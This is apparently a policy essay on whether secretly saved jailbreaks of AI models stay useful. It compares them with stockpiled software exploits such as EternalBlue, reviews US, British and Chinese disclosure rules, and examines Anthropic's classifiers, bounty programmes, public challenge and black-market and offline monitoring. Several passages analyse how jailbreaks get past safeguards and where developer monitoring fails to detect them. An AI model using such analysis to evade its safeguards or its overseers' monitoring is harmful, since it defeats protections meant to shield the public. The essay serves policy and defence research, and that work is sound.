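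Different people are also finding the same flaws at nearly the same time. New Linux kernel rules tell developers to treat any bug found with AI as already public, after the kernel's security team saw researchers with AI tools report identical bugs, sometimes on the same day (Antipov, 2026, *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*). In an OpenAI experiment, a model found 948 kernel flaws that would let a user gain extra privileges, and people were already discussing roughly a third of them publicly (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*).

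Controlled tests show a similar but limited overlap. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the source files that contained real flaws AI had already found. Across repeated runs the models found most of them again, although no single run did, and using several different models helped further. Searching a whole program without knowing where to look would be harder. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents and found that they tended to miss the same flaws. All eight together found only one more flaw than the best four, and missed 23.

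A secret flaw that current AI tools can find may stay secret only very briefly, while one that they all miss may last until a better model arrives. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed, and missed only four that the predecessor had found. It is therefore less realistic to assume that the risk of discovery is the same every year, because many secret flaws may be found soon after a new model comes out.

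Kernel fixes per release have tripled. If a secret exploit's risk of exposure had also tripled, RAND's median lifespan of five years would, by a rough calculation, fall to about 20 months. The risk would have to rise twentyfold to bring the median down to three months.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on attackers. VulnCheck, a company that tracks the use of software flaws in attacks, traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. It could confirm attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general (Joos, 2026). Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" (quoted in The Next Web). If AI were mainly uncovering flaws that attackers already knew about, more of the 1,061 should have been used in known attacks, though a careful attacker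 might have used some without leaving a trace.

A flaw also keeps working for some time after someone reports it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to software makers. The median time from report to published fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome was faster in 2026, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for those that credited an AI system. For many products, then, the wait for a fix alone is about as long as the half-life that a saved jailbreak needs.

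### What happened to 0DIN's jailbreaks

The figures for jailbreaks are much lower. 0DIN pays researchers bounties for jailbreaks and tries its catalogue of them on each new model at release. It reports that 130 of its jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

These counts are not quite survival rates, because 0DIN does not give the size of its catalogue or say whether it used the same one each time. A bounty programme normally keeps adding entries, and if some of the 91 were new, fewer than 91 of the original 130 still worked. The company also does not say how many of the 11 were universal and how many worked only for a narrow or nearly harmless request.

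If the catalogue is treated as fixed, the share that still worked fell to 8.5% between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. That is about 3.6 halvings, so the implied half-life is 0.28 times the interval between the two releases. 0DIN does not date its Opus tests, but Anthropic released the earlier Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so Opus 4.7 came out less than seven months before Fable 5. The half-life was therefore less than two months, and about 17 days if the releases were two months apart.

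Both results are below the three-month break-even, and the unfinished test probably doesn't explain the gap. Even with an interval of seven months, about 26 of the original jailbreaks would have had to work on Fable 5 for the half-life to reach three months.

Most of the loss came with one model, Fable 5. It stopped 88% of the jailbreaks that had worked on Opus 4.8, probably because Anthropic had put much stronger safeguards around it. Opus 4.8 had stopped only 30% of those that had worked on its predecessor. If later models had continued at that rate, a saved jailbreak could have had a half-life above three months.

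With a 12% chance that the technique would survive, waiting for Fable 5 was worthwhile only if the new model was more than eight times as useful to the attacker as Opus 4.8. That seems unlikely for most purposes, but it is possible for some kinds of hacking, given how far Claude Mythos surpassed the previous flagship at attacking Firefox.

0DIN has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks. The post that reports the figures also invites readers to request a trial. Customers have more reason to buy the scanner if they believe that every new model is still vulnerable, so 0DIN has a reason to count generously. The steep decline is less useful as advertising, which makes it somewhat more credible than the claim that 11 jailbreaks are a serious threat. Outsiders can't check either claim without seeing the catalogue and the test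 requests.

### Why a secret jailbreak may last longer

0DIN rewards researchers for disclosing jailbreaks responsibly, which gives developers a chance to learn about them. A developer that knows a technique can train the next model to resist it, build a classifier that recognises it, and check before release that the defence works. The developer can't do this for a jailbreak it has never seen, although a secret jailbreak may still fail because a classifier trained on known techniques can also catch similar ones.

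The catalogue may also contain easier techniques than those a well-funded group would save, because bounty hunters are paid for each find and have little reason to spend months on one. Software bounties offer some evidence that lesser finds are duplicated more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, told Herr and colleagues that other people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. Severity is not the same as difficulty, but a simple technique that many people could think of is unlikely to stay secret for long.

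If the catalogued jailbreaks had a half-life of just under two months, a secret one would need to last only about one and a half times as long to be worth saving. If their half-life was 17 days, it would need to last more than five times as long. 0DIN's figures therefore count against saving well-known or simple techniques, but they don't settle whether a strong private one is worth saving.

Rediscovery also depends on how well the developer has protected the model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models in which software combined components of known attacks. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in two of the models but no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one in either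 of those two models by the same method would cost more than $14,000, over a hundred times the cost for the weakest model.

If one team's software can find hundreds of jailbreaks in a model, another team can probably find many of the same ones. Each jailbreak is then hard to keep secret, but an attacker who loses one can easily find another. Ablon and Bogart made a similar point about software, that fixing one flaw gives users only modest protection when flaws are plentiful. For an attacker on a weakly protected model, the chance of having any working jailbreak matters more than the half-life of a particular one. Such an attacker has little reason to save jailbreaks, since they can search for a new one when they need it.

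On the two stronger models, a universal jailbreak would be scarce and worth protecting. Someone who found one through unusual skill might be the only person to know it for a long time. FAR.AI's result does not show how long, because its test used known types of attack and deliberately left some out. FAR.AI also notes that expert attackers could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models, so a skilled rival may still find a technique that its software missed.

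### Software flaws and jailbreaks compared

| | Flaw in installed software | Jailbreak on a hosted model | Jailbreak on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate repair | The maker writes a patch and users install it | The developer changes the model or its classifiers for everyone | The developer cannot change copies that people have downloaded |
| Accidental repair | The maker rewrites the code | The developer retrains the model or adds a classifier for another purpose | None for existing copies |
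| Old versions | Often stay in use | End when the developer withdraws them | Work for as long as someone keeps a copy |
| Other possible targets | Products that share the code | Models from other developers | Later models with the same weakness |

A developer that hosts its own model has the most control over how long jailbreaks last, because its fixes reach everyone at once and it can update a classifier without changing the model. With installed software, an exploit can stay useful long after a patch is released because users delay installing it. Ablon and Bogart point to industrial control systems, where old versions stay in place because upgrades would interrupt the business. On a hosted model, a jailbreak stops working once the developer blocks it and withdraws older versions.

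Retraining resembles rewriting software code, which the exploit developers named as the most common reason exploits stop working. Both can remove a weakness that the maker didn't know was there. But rewriting one part of a program usually leaves flaws elsewhere untouched, while a change in training can alter how a model responds to a wide range of requests. AI developers also replace their flagship models often, and any release could accidentally fix the weakness that a saved jailbreak relies on.

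Even so, an attacker who understands why a jailbreak works and can adapt it may keep using it after a partial repair. The exact technique then has a shorter half-life than the attacker's knowledge, so 0DIN's test of fixed catalogue entries would understate how long a skilled attacker could continue to get past the safeguards.

A jailbreak that one developer has blocked may also still work on another developer's model. Ablon and Bogart found a similar case in software, where Microsoft patched a flaw that remained secret and usable in another company's product containing the same code. FAR.AI reports that defences already exist for every weakness it found, and that other developers run such defences on their own models. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model can switch to the least protected one, but this helps only if that model is capable enough for the attack.

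Jailbreaks of open-weight models are the nearest equivalent to RAND's "immortal" flaws. Such a jailbreak works for as long as the attacker keeps a copy of the model, but that copy never improves. An attacker who wants a better model must hope the jailbreak also works on the next release, as with hosted models.

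## EternalBlue and government rules for keeping or disclosing vulnerabilities

Someone can also steal a secret technique and make it public. This happened to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect US government systems. Its stolen tool, EternalBlue, broke into computers running Microsoft Windows, and attackers used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. Several governments have published rules for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, but they wrote the main ones before anyone was jailbreaking AI chatbots.

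### From secret tool to global attack

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report based on interviews with former employees. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret because exploiting it produced so much intelligence, which one former employee compared to "fishing with dynamite". Five years is about the median lifespan that RAND estimated for secret exploits.

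In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, starting with some that attacked equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators were examining whether an NSA operative had left those tools on a remote computer by mistake about three years earlier. The operative admitted the error soon afterwards, but the NSA did not warn the companies. It monitored for signs that anyone else was using the tools and found none, but this monitoring could not detect someone who had taken the tools and not yet used them.

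When the NSA learned that EternalBlue had also been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the attack code in April. Goodin recounts in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, and that many organisations had not installed the patch when the WannaCry attack began in May.

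WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017). Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, and the health service estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

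NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread using passwords taken from infected machines and two stolen NSA tools, one of which was EternalBlue. The US government blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue caused only part of that damage, because NotPetya could use the stolen passwords to reach computers that had the patch.

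### What the leak cost, and who paid

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused the US government of "stockpiling" flaws that it could not keep secret, and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given users years to install the patch instead of two months. Some danger would have remained, because attackers can study a patch to work out the flaw it fixes.

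When EternalBlue leaked, the NSA lost a valuable tool, but hospitals, shipping companies and other Windows users suffered most of the harm. An agency that considers only its own losses will therefore keep too many flaws secret. A theft can also expose many flaws at once, so each one an agency adds to its collection makes a possible leak more harmful.

EternalBlue's history also suggests that skilled targets can copy a tool used against them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group, Buckeye, had been using variants of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers release. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt them from an NSA attack it had observed. The target of an attack planned with a jailbroken AI model would have less to copy, because it would see the attack but not the jailbreak. The developer hosting the model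 could more easily see how the jailbreak worked.

A leaked jailbreak would probably do less lasting damage than EternalBlue if it worked only on hosted models, because developers can fix those for everyone at once. If it worked on open-weight models, the situation would be worse than it was with Windows.

### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose or keep secret a software flaw it knows about. "Equities" are different agencies' interests in the decision. The process dates from 2010, so it existed while the NSA was using EternalBlue. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argued that the NSA seemed to have engaged with the process only when a public leak was unavoidable.

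The White House published a new charter for the process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. *Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (Sauter, 2017) reproduces the charter and the White House's statement. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

The Equities Review Board, which decides whether to keep or disclose a vulnerability, has members from ten bodies: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Central Intelligence Agency. The NSA, one of the agencies with the most to gain from secrecy, takes part through the Department of Defense and runs the secretariat that administers the process.

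An agency must submit a flaw for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known if the product's maker knows about it, even if the public doesn't.

The agency notifies the secretariat as soon as practicable and recommends disclosing or keeping the flaw. The secretariat informs the other members within one business day, and any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies disagree, their specialists have seven business days to seek a consensus before the board takes up the case. The board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to do so within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders that decision every year.

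The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do and whether enough users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying or law enforcement, and considers whether agencies could get the same results another way. It also considers the damage to relations with companies and foreign governments if they learned what the US had known. The charter assigns no weights to these factors. The case for disclosing EternalBlue and the case for keeping it would both have been very strong, so a board following the charter could still have decided to keep it.

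The board can also choose something between full disclosure and secrecy. It can tell people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, or inform allied governments in secret.

The exceptions could cover many flaws. An agreement with a foreign government or a private supplier, such as an NDA, can prevent the US from disclosing a flaw, and the charter also exempts some sensitive operations. The details of these exceptions are in a classified annex. Each agency keeps its own list of exempt flaws and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are.

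An earlier case shows how a purchase can avoid review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the technical details. A supplier that wants to keep selling the same exploit has good reason to offer such a deal. It could do the same with a jailbreak, by selling an agency the model's answers without explaining how it got them.

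The charter is executive policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress. The PATCH Act, introduced in May 2017, would have put the process into law, but it did not pass.

### What the US has counted

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations of cases from earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had been patched.

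The appendix omits how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they kept. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, a classified version for the congressional intelligence committees covers how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the 39 disclosed flaws were nearly all of those the government reviewed or a small share.

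US officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If the 39 disclosed flaws were 90% of the year's decisions, the government kept about four. At that rate, and with RAND's average lifespan of 6.9 years, the collection would settle at around 30 flaws. If the government instead kept as many as it disclosed, the total would be around 270. Both estimates leave out the exempt flaws. The size of the collection is also a poor measure of the danger, because a single tool like EternalBlue can matter more than dozens of minor ones.

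### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, published its *Equities Process* in 2018. Like the US charter, it starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw first and pass difficult cases to a more senior board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that oversees the process and can escalate exceptional cases as far as the foreign secretary.

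Britain gives economic departments a smaller role than the US does, but a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, reviews how GCHQ runs the process. The US charter has no comparable outside supervision. The British exceptions include flaws that a foreign partner reviewed before sharing them, and flaws in products that are no longer supported by their maker or are insecure by design. The partner exception means that two allied agencies could share a flaw that only one of them had reviewed.

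Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software or network equipment to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is available and bars people from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The Chinese state therefore learns of new flaws, usually before a patch exists, whereas the US and British governments use their processes to decide whether to disclose flaws they already hold.

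In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national emergency response centre. The centre's partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports. The evidence that it uses them for hacking is weaker, because neither source traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

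Earlier research suggests the same. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security usually published flaws quickly but took much longer to publish some of the most dangerous ones. The company later found that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of many of the delayed entries.

China has also punished a company that told the maker first. An Alibaba Cloud engineer reported Log4Shell to the software's volunteer maintainers in November 2021, as coordinated disclosure normally requires. The following month, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not informing the authorities promptly. Such penalties give companies a reason to tell the state at least as soon as they tell the people who can fix the flaw.

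### The clearinghouse and the cryptography discoveries of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help develop and distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

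The law firm DWT (2026) called the order's details sparse, and the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained that the order does not explain how flaws found by AI will reach the people who must defend against them. The order mentions distributing patches but sets no deadline for telling a product's maker about a flaw. It also does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or forbid the NSA from using what it learns through the clearinghouse. This does not show that the NSA would use that information, but companies have no written assurance that it won't.

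In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms.

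*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that discussions between the companies and the government began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices acknowledged the discoveries in a statement on December 2, in which the NSA assessed that they did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described how a week of mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

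Ordinary coordinated disclosure is poorly suited to this case because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single maker can issue a patch. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. An embargo until everyone was safe could therefore last for years. Telling people to upgrade without revealing the method resembles the middle option in the 2017 charter, although the companies' statement does not mention it.

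The method may not stay secret for long. Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, so a foreign laboratory might well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge this danger and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. If a released model can do such work, a jailbreak that gets past those safeguards could give an outsider the help the companies are trying to withhold, which would make the jailbreak unusually valuable to an intelligence agency.

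The NSA is in a difficult position because it both breaks codes and protects them. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, described a proposal to give the agency a first look at any significant AI code-breaking discovery. The sources also claimed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA then disputed that it was slowing AI. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. A compulsory first look would bring the US closer to China's rule, though for a much narrower class of discoveries.

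### Whether the rules cover a jailbreak held by an agency

The 2017 charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The charter's examples of components include security procedures and internal controls. On a broad reading, this definition covers jailbreaks, because an AI model runs on an information system, its safeguards are a kind of internal control, and a jailbreak exploits a weakness in them.

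The second half of the definition fits less well. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon does not expose or damage any information on the developer's system, although one that makes an AI agent reveal a user's private files clearly does. An agency could therefore accept that the jailbreak that reveals files is a vulnerability but argue that the other is only a misuse of the product.

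The charter gives that argument some support, because it excludes from review the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. Many jailbreaks could fit this description, since they consist only of text typed into the box that every customer uses. But the exclusion refers to devices and appears beside others about poor configuration and engineering tools, so its drafters were probably thinking of equipment such as industrial controllers. The charter does not settle the matter, and the agency that holds the jailbreak makes the first decision on whether to submit it.

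| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover a jailbreak held by an agency? |
|---|---|---|
| US equities process | Flaws that US agencies hold and the maker does not know about | Unclear, and the agency makes the first decision |
| US clearinghouse | Software vulnerabilities, through voluntary cooperation | It creates no duty for an agency to disclose one |
| British equities process | Flaws that GCHQ considers for disclosure | Unclear, with an exception for products insecure by design |
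| China's 2021 rule | Flaws that companies learn about in their own products | No, because the duty to report falls on companies |

The British process also does not cover the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department outside GCHQ. The institute's practice of reporting jailbreaks to developers therefore does not come from the equities rules. China's 2021 rule does not define "vulnerability". If officials applied it to AI models, a Chinese developer that learned of a jailbreak would have to report it to the state within 48 hours, adding to any jailbreaks the state already held.

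Even if the US process covered jailbreaks, its timetable would suit them poorly. The steps before a disputed case reaches the board can take 13 business days, about as long as the shortest half-life implied by 0DIN's counts. Annual reconsideration would be too slow for the jailbreaks that last. Model capability would double almost three times between reviews at the 4.3-month doubling time used in the essay on saved jailbreaks, so a jailbreak judged harmless at one review could be dangerous well before the next. The charter's criteria do not include how much more useful a flaw might become.

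Official proposals have so far concentrated on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", through existing channels where possible. The Secure AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill that did not pass, would have updated national vulnerability databases to include AI flaws. CNAS's proposed process for receiving jailbreak reports would help outsiders tell the government what they find. None of the three would require an intelligence agency to submit its own jailbreaks for review. That would take a change to the charter's definition or a clear statement that the definition already covers them.

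No public evidence shows that any state stockpiles jailbreaks, but the NSA has opportunities to find them. Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The order allows officials to share their assessments of a model's cyber capabilities with its developer, but it has no rule on what they should do with a jailbreak they find during testing.

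The US may also have less need for a stockpile of jailbreaks than other states. It can ask American developers for a version of a model with fewer safeguards, and if it gets one, it does not need a jailbreak. A rival state that wants to use the same model cannot do this, so it has a stronger reason to collect jailbreaks, and the US rules do not require it to disclose them.

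## What a developer can see of privately held jailbreaks

A company that hosts its own AI model can study how people use it, so it is better placed than any outside researcher to notice a secret jailbreak. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what a developer looks for and what it finds. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the extra protections against weapons-related misuse that it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Risk Report* (2026) reviewed those protections in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model.

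Both times, Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would obtain a powerful jailbreak unknown to the public. But it was considering individuals and small groups with limited resources who want help with a weapon now, so its judgement is a poor guide to which jailbreaks a well-funded organisation might be saving for later.

### Why Anthropic worries most about public jailbreaks

Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore focuses on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which leave the model's answers nearly as accurate and detailed as they would be without safeguards. Anthropic admits that someone might get a useful plan from a single session, and it is less confident that its protections would work in that case.

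An attacker could find such a jailbreak on the internet, discover one alone or get one privately from someone else. Anthropic considers the internet the most likely source. For most AI models that lack classifiers, people have already published highly effective universal jailbreaks, which anyone can use without special skill. The 2025 protections were mainly meant to end that situation for Anthropic's most capable models. The company counts a jailbreak as publicly known only if a search for a term like "jailbreak" readily turns it up, so a technique that circulates within a closed forum is still nonpublic.

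Anthropic argued in 2025 that an attacker working alone would have to find a jailbreak well before the bounty hunters, professional testers and hobbyists who were also looking, because the company could fix it once any of them reported or published it. By February 2026 it was arguing instead that extensive testing had turned up only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model's answers significantly worse. Many also exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak might block others that nobody had reported.

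The two arguments are in tension. If universal jailbreaks are so scarce that many skilled people find only a few, someone who finds one has less reason to fear that others will find it soon. The point about overlapping weaknesses is stronger, and Anthropic has some evidence for it. Its researchers took about 16,000 prompts that testers had used against an earlier system and split them by date. They had a language model write variations on the earlier half, then trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But all the prompts came from one testing exercise, so the later ones probably resembled the earlier ones more than a technique from a separate, well-funded team would.

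Anthropic thinks a private purchase is unlikely because the seller would have to deal only with buyers who would not report the jailbreak for a bounty, the attacker would have to be one of those few buyers, and the purchase itself would risk detection. This argument is convincing when the attacker is a lone terrorist, but an intelligence agency can get a jailbreak from its own staff, a contractor or an ally without using a black market. Secret software exploits already change hands this way, as the purchases in RAND's collection show.

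Anthropic's rating of the overall risk, "very low but not negligible", also referred to harm from its existing models. A group that holds a universal jailbreak and waits to use it does no harm in the meantime, so the rating could have been correct even if several groups had stockpiled jailbreaks.

The February report separately rates as low, with substantial uncertainty, the risk from better-resourced groups that might develop entirely new biological or chemical weapons, because Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help them much. Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the requests such a group might make, partly because doing so could obstruct valuable biological research. The report recommends that more capable models be protected well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. The low rating depended on the model's limited abilities,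 and an attacker who saves a jailbreak is waiting for a more capable model.

Neither report is much of a guide to jailbreaks for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The assumption that attackers need months of help is also less reliable for hacking, where a single session might be enough.

### The 2025 public challenge

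Anthropic's best-known evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes from a public challenge it opened in early 2025. Participants tried to get past a set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic scored each answer by how many of the expected details it contained, and participants could use the scores to improve their next attempt.

Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them, about 1%, went on to answer all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after answering the other seven questions, nobody completed the last one in less than three hours of active work.

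That last figure matters to anyone hoping to buy or save a jailbreak, because participants had to adapt the successful techniques to each question. The techniques were universal only in that one general strategy could be made to work on every question. A buyer without the finder's skill might get much less from it. This supports Anthropic's doubts about private sales to amateurs, but it matters less to an organisation that employs the people who found the jailbreak.

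The jailbreaks also produced weaker answers than a model without safeguards. When the average scores for the eight questions are added up, the successful jailbreaks' total is about 69% of the unguarded model's, though they scored slightly higher on one question. Anthropic cautions that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore reflect how much detail participants needed to win, and a patient attacker might have extracted more.

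Anthropic lists other limits of the challenge. The classifiers it later put on its products were smaller than the ones tested and set to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. A real attacker's questions might also be easier to get answered than the eight in the test. Few people had practice against models guarded by classifiers in early 2025, so attackers will probably improve, as will the defences. In a previous study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions.

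Fifty hours is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist, but a professional works that long in little more than a week. Skill seems to be scarcer than time, since only four of the 339 participants succeeded, but a state can hire skilled people. Anyone who already had a good technique and wanted to keep it private had good reason to avoid the challenge.

### What bounties bring in

Anthropic pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in an invitation-only round before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The safeguards report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 for the programme that followed. By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, with smaller payments for narrower ones, and an average of more than 100 people a month had actively taken part since May 2025.

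Participants sign an NDA and use special accounts to try to get answers to eight harmful biological questions. Anthropic can monitor everything they try on those accounts and train its classifiers on it. The company also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that someone else has posted on a public forum. It hopes to attract jailbreaks that people might otherwise sell or keep to themselves.

If a universal jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, the top payment is $900 an hour. That may well persuade an independent researcher to report it, but it would hardly influence an intelligence agency. Anthropic recognises that the programme could fail if jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere. It looks for signs of this on black markets, but a private sale to a government would leave no advertised price.

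Someone who plans to save a jailbreak for later will not test it on an account that Anthropic is watching. They can still lose it if a bounty hunter finds the same weakness, or one similar enough that the same repair fixes both. The risk depends on how the bounty hunters compare with the people withholding jailbreaks.

A second Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some evidence on this. In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) concludes from it that the UK AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that the institute is near the limit of what is possible. If one government team can find jailbreaks that more than 100 paid bounty hunters miss, another government's team probably can too, and it would have no duty to report them. Anthropic plans to improve its internal testing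 until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined, which implies that it was not yet better.

A developer could roughly estimate how many jailbreaks two independent groups have both missed by comparing what each group found. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If bounty hunters find ten universal jailbreaks and government testers find eight, with four found by both, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The groups have found 14 different jailbreaks between them, so about six are still unknown to both. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. Those worth stockpiling are probably harder to find than most, so the true number would tend to be higher.

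Not all developers have this source of information. OpenAI pays similar bounties, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Google DeepMind excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programmes. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for one of Google's models therefore has no bounty to weigh against a buyer's offer, and Google is less likely to hear about it.

### Watching the black markets and the logs

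Anthropic pays outside companies to search hidden parts of the internet for universal jailbreaks, for markets that sell them, and for stolen keys that give access to its models. By February 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak for its newer classifiers that had been public since May 2025, and the outside companies had not found one in private forums. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say whether there were none or the investigators failed to get into the right places.

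This kind of monitoring works only when someone offers, requests or discusses a jailbreak where an investigator can see it. It could expose a careless seller or a boastful group member. It would miss a team that develops a jailbreak and keeps it within the organisation, however long the monitoring ran.

A developer is more likely to catch someone who keeps a jailbreak private if it checks its own records. This is called offline monitoring. The developer analyses past conversations, which is too late to stop a harmful answer, but it can use slower and more powerful classifiers than those that screen live conversations. In 2025, Anthropic called this "an important backstop" that could reveal jailbreaks in use and show how often people got past the live classifiers.

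The company also planned to run the offline classifiers on bounty hunters' accounts to see how many successful jailbreaks the classifiers caught. That test would measure the share of jailbreaks that a developer can notice when nobody reports them, which is very relevant to stockpiling.

By February 2026 Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". This probably helped anyone with a saved jailbreak, because offline monitoring is the only one of these methods that could directly detect the holder trying it on a new model. Even if Anthropic prioritised it, offline monitoring might miss a few test requests among very many ordinary conversations, and it cannot detect a jailbreak that nobody uses.

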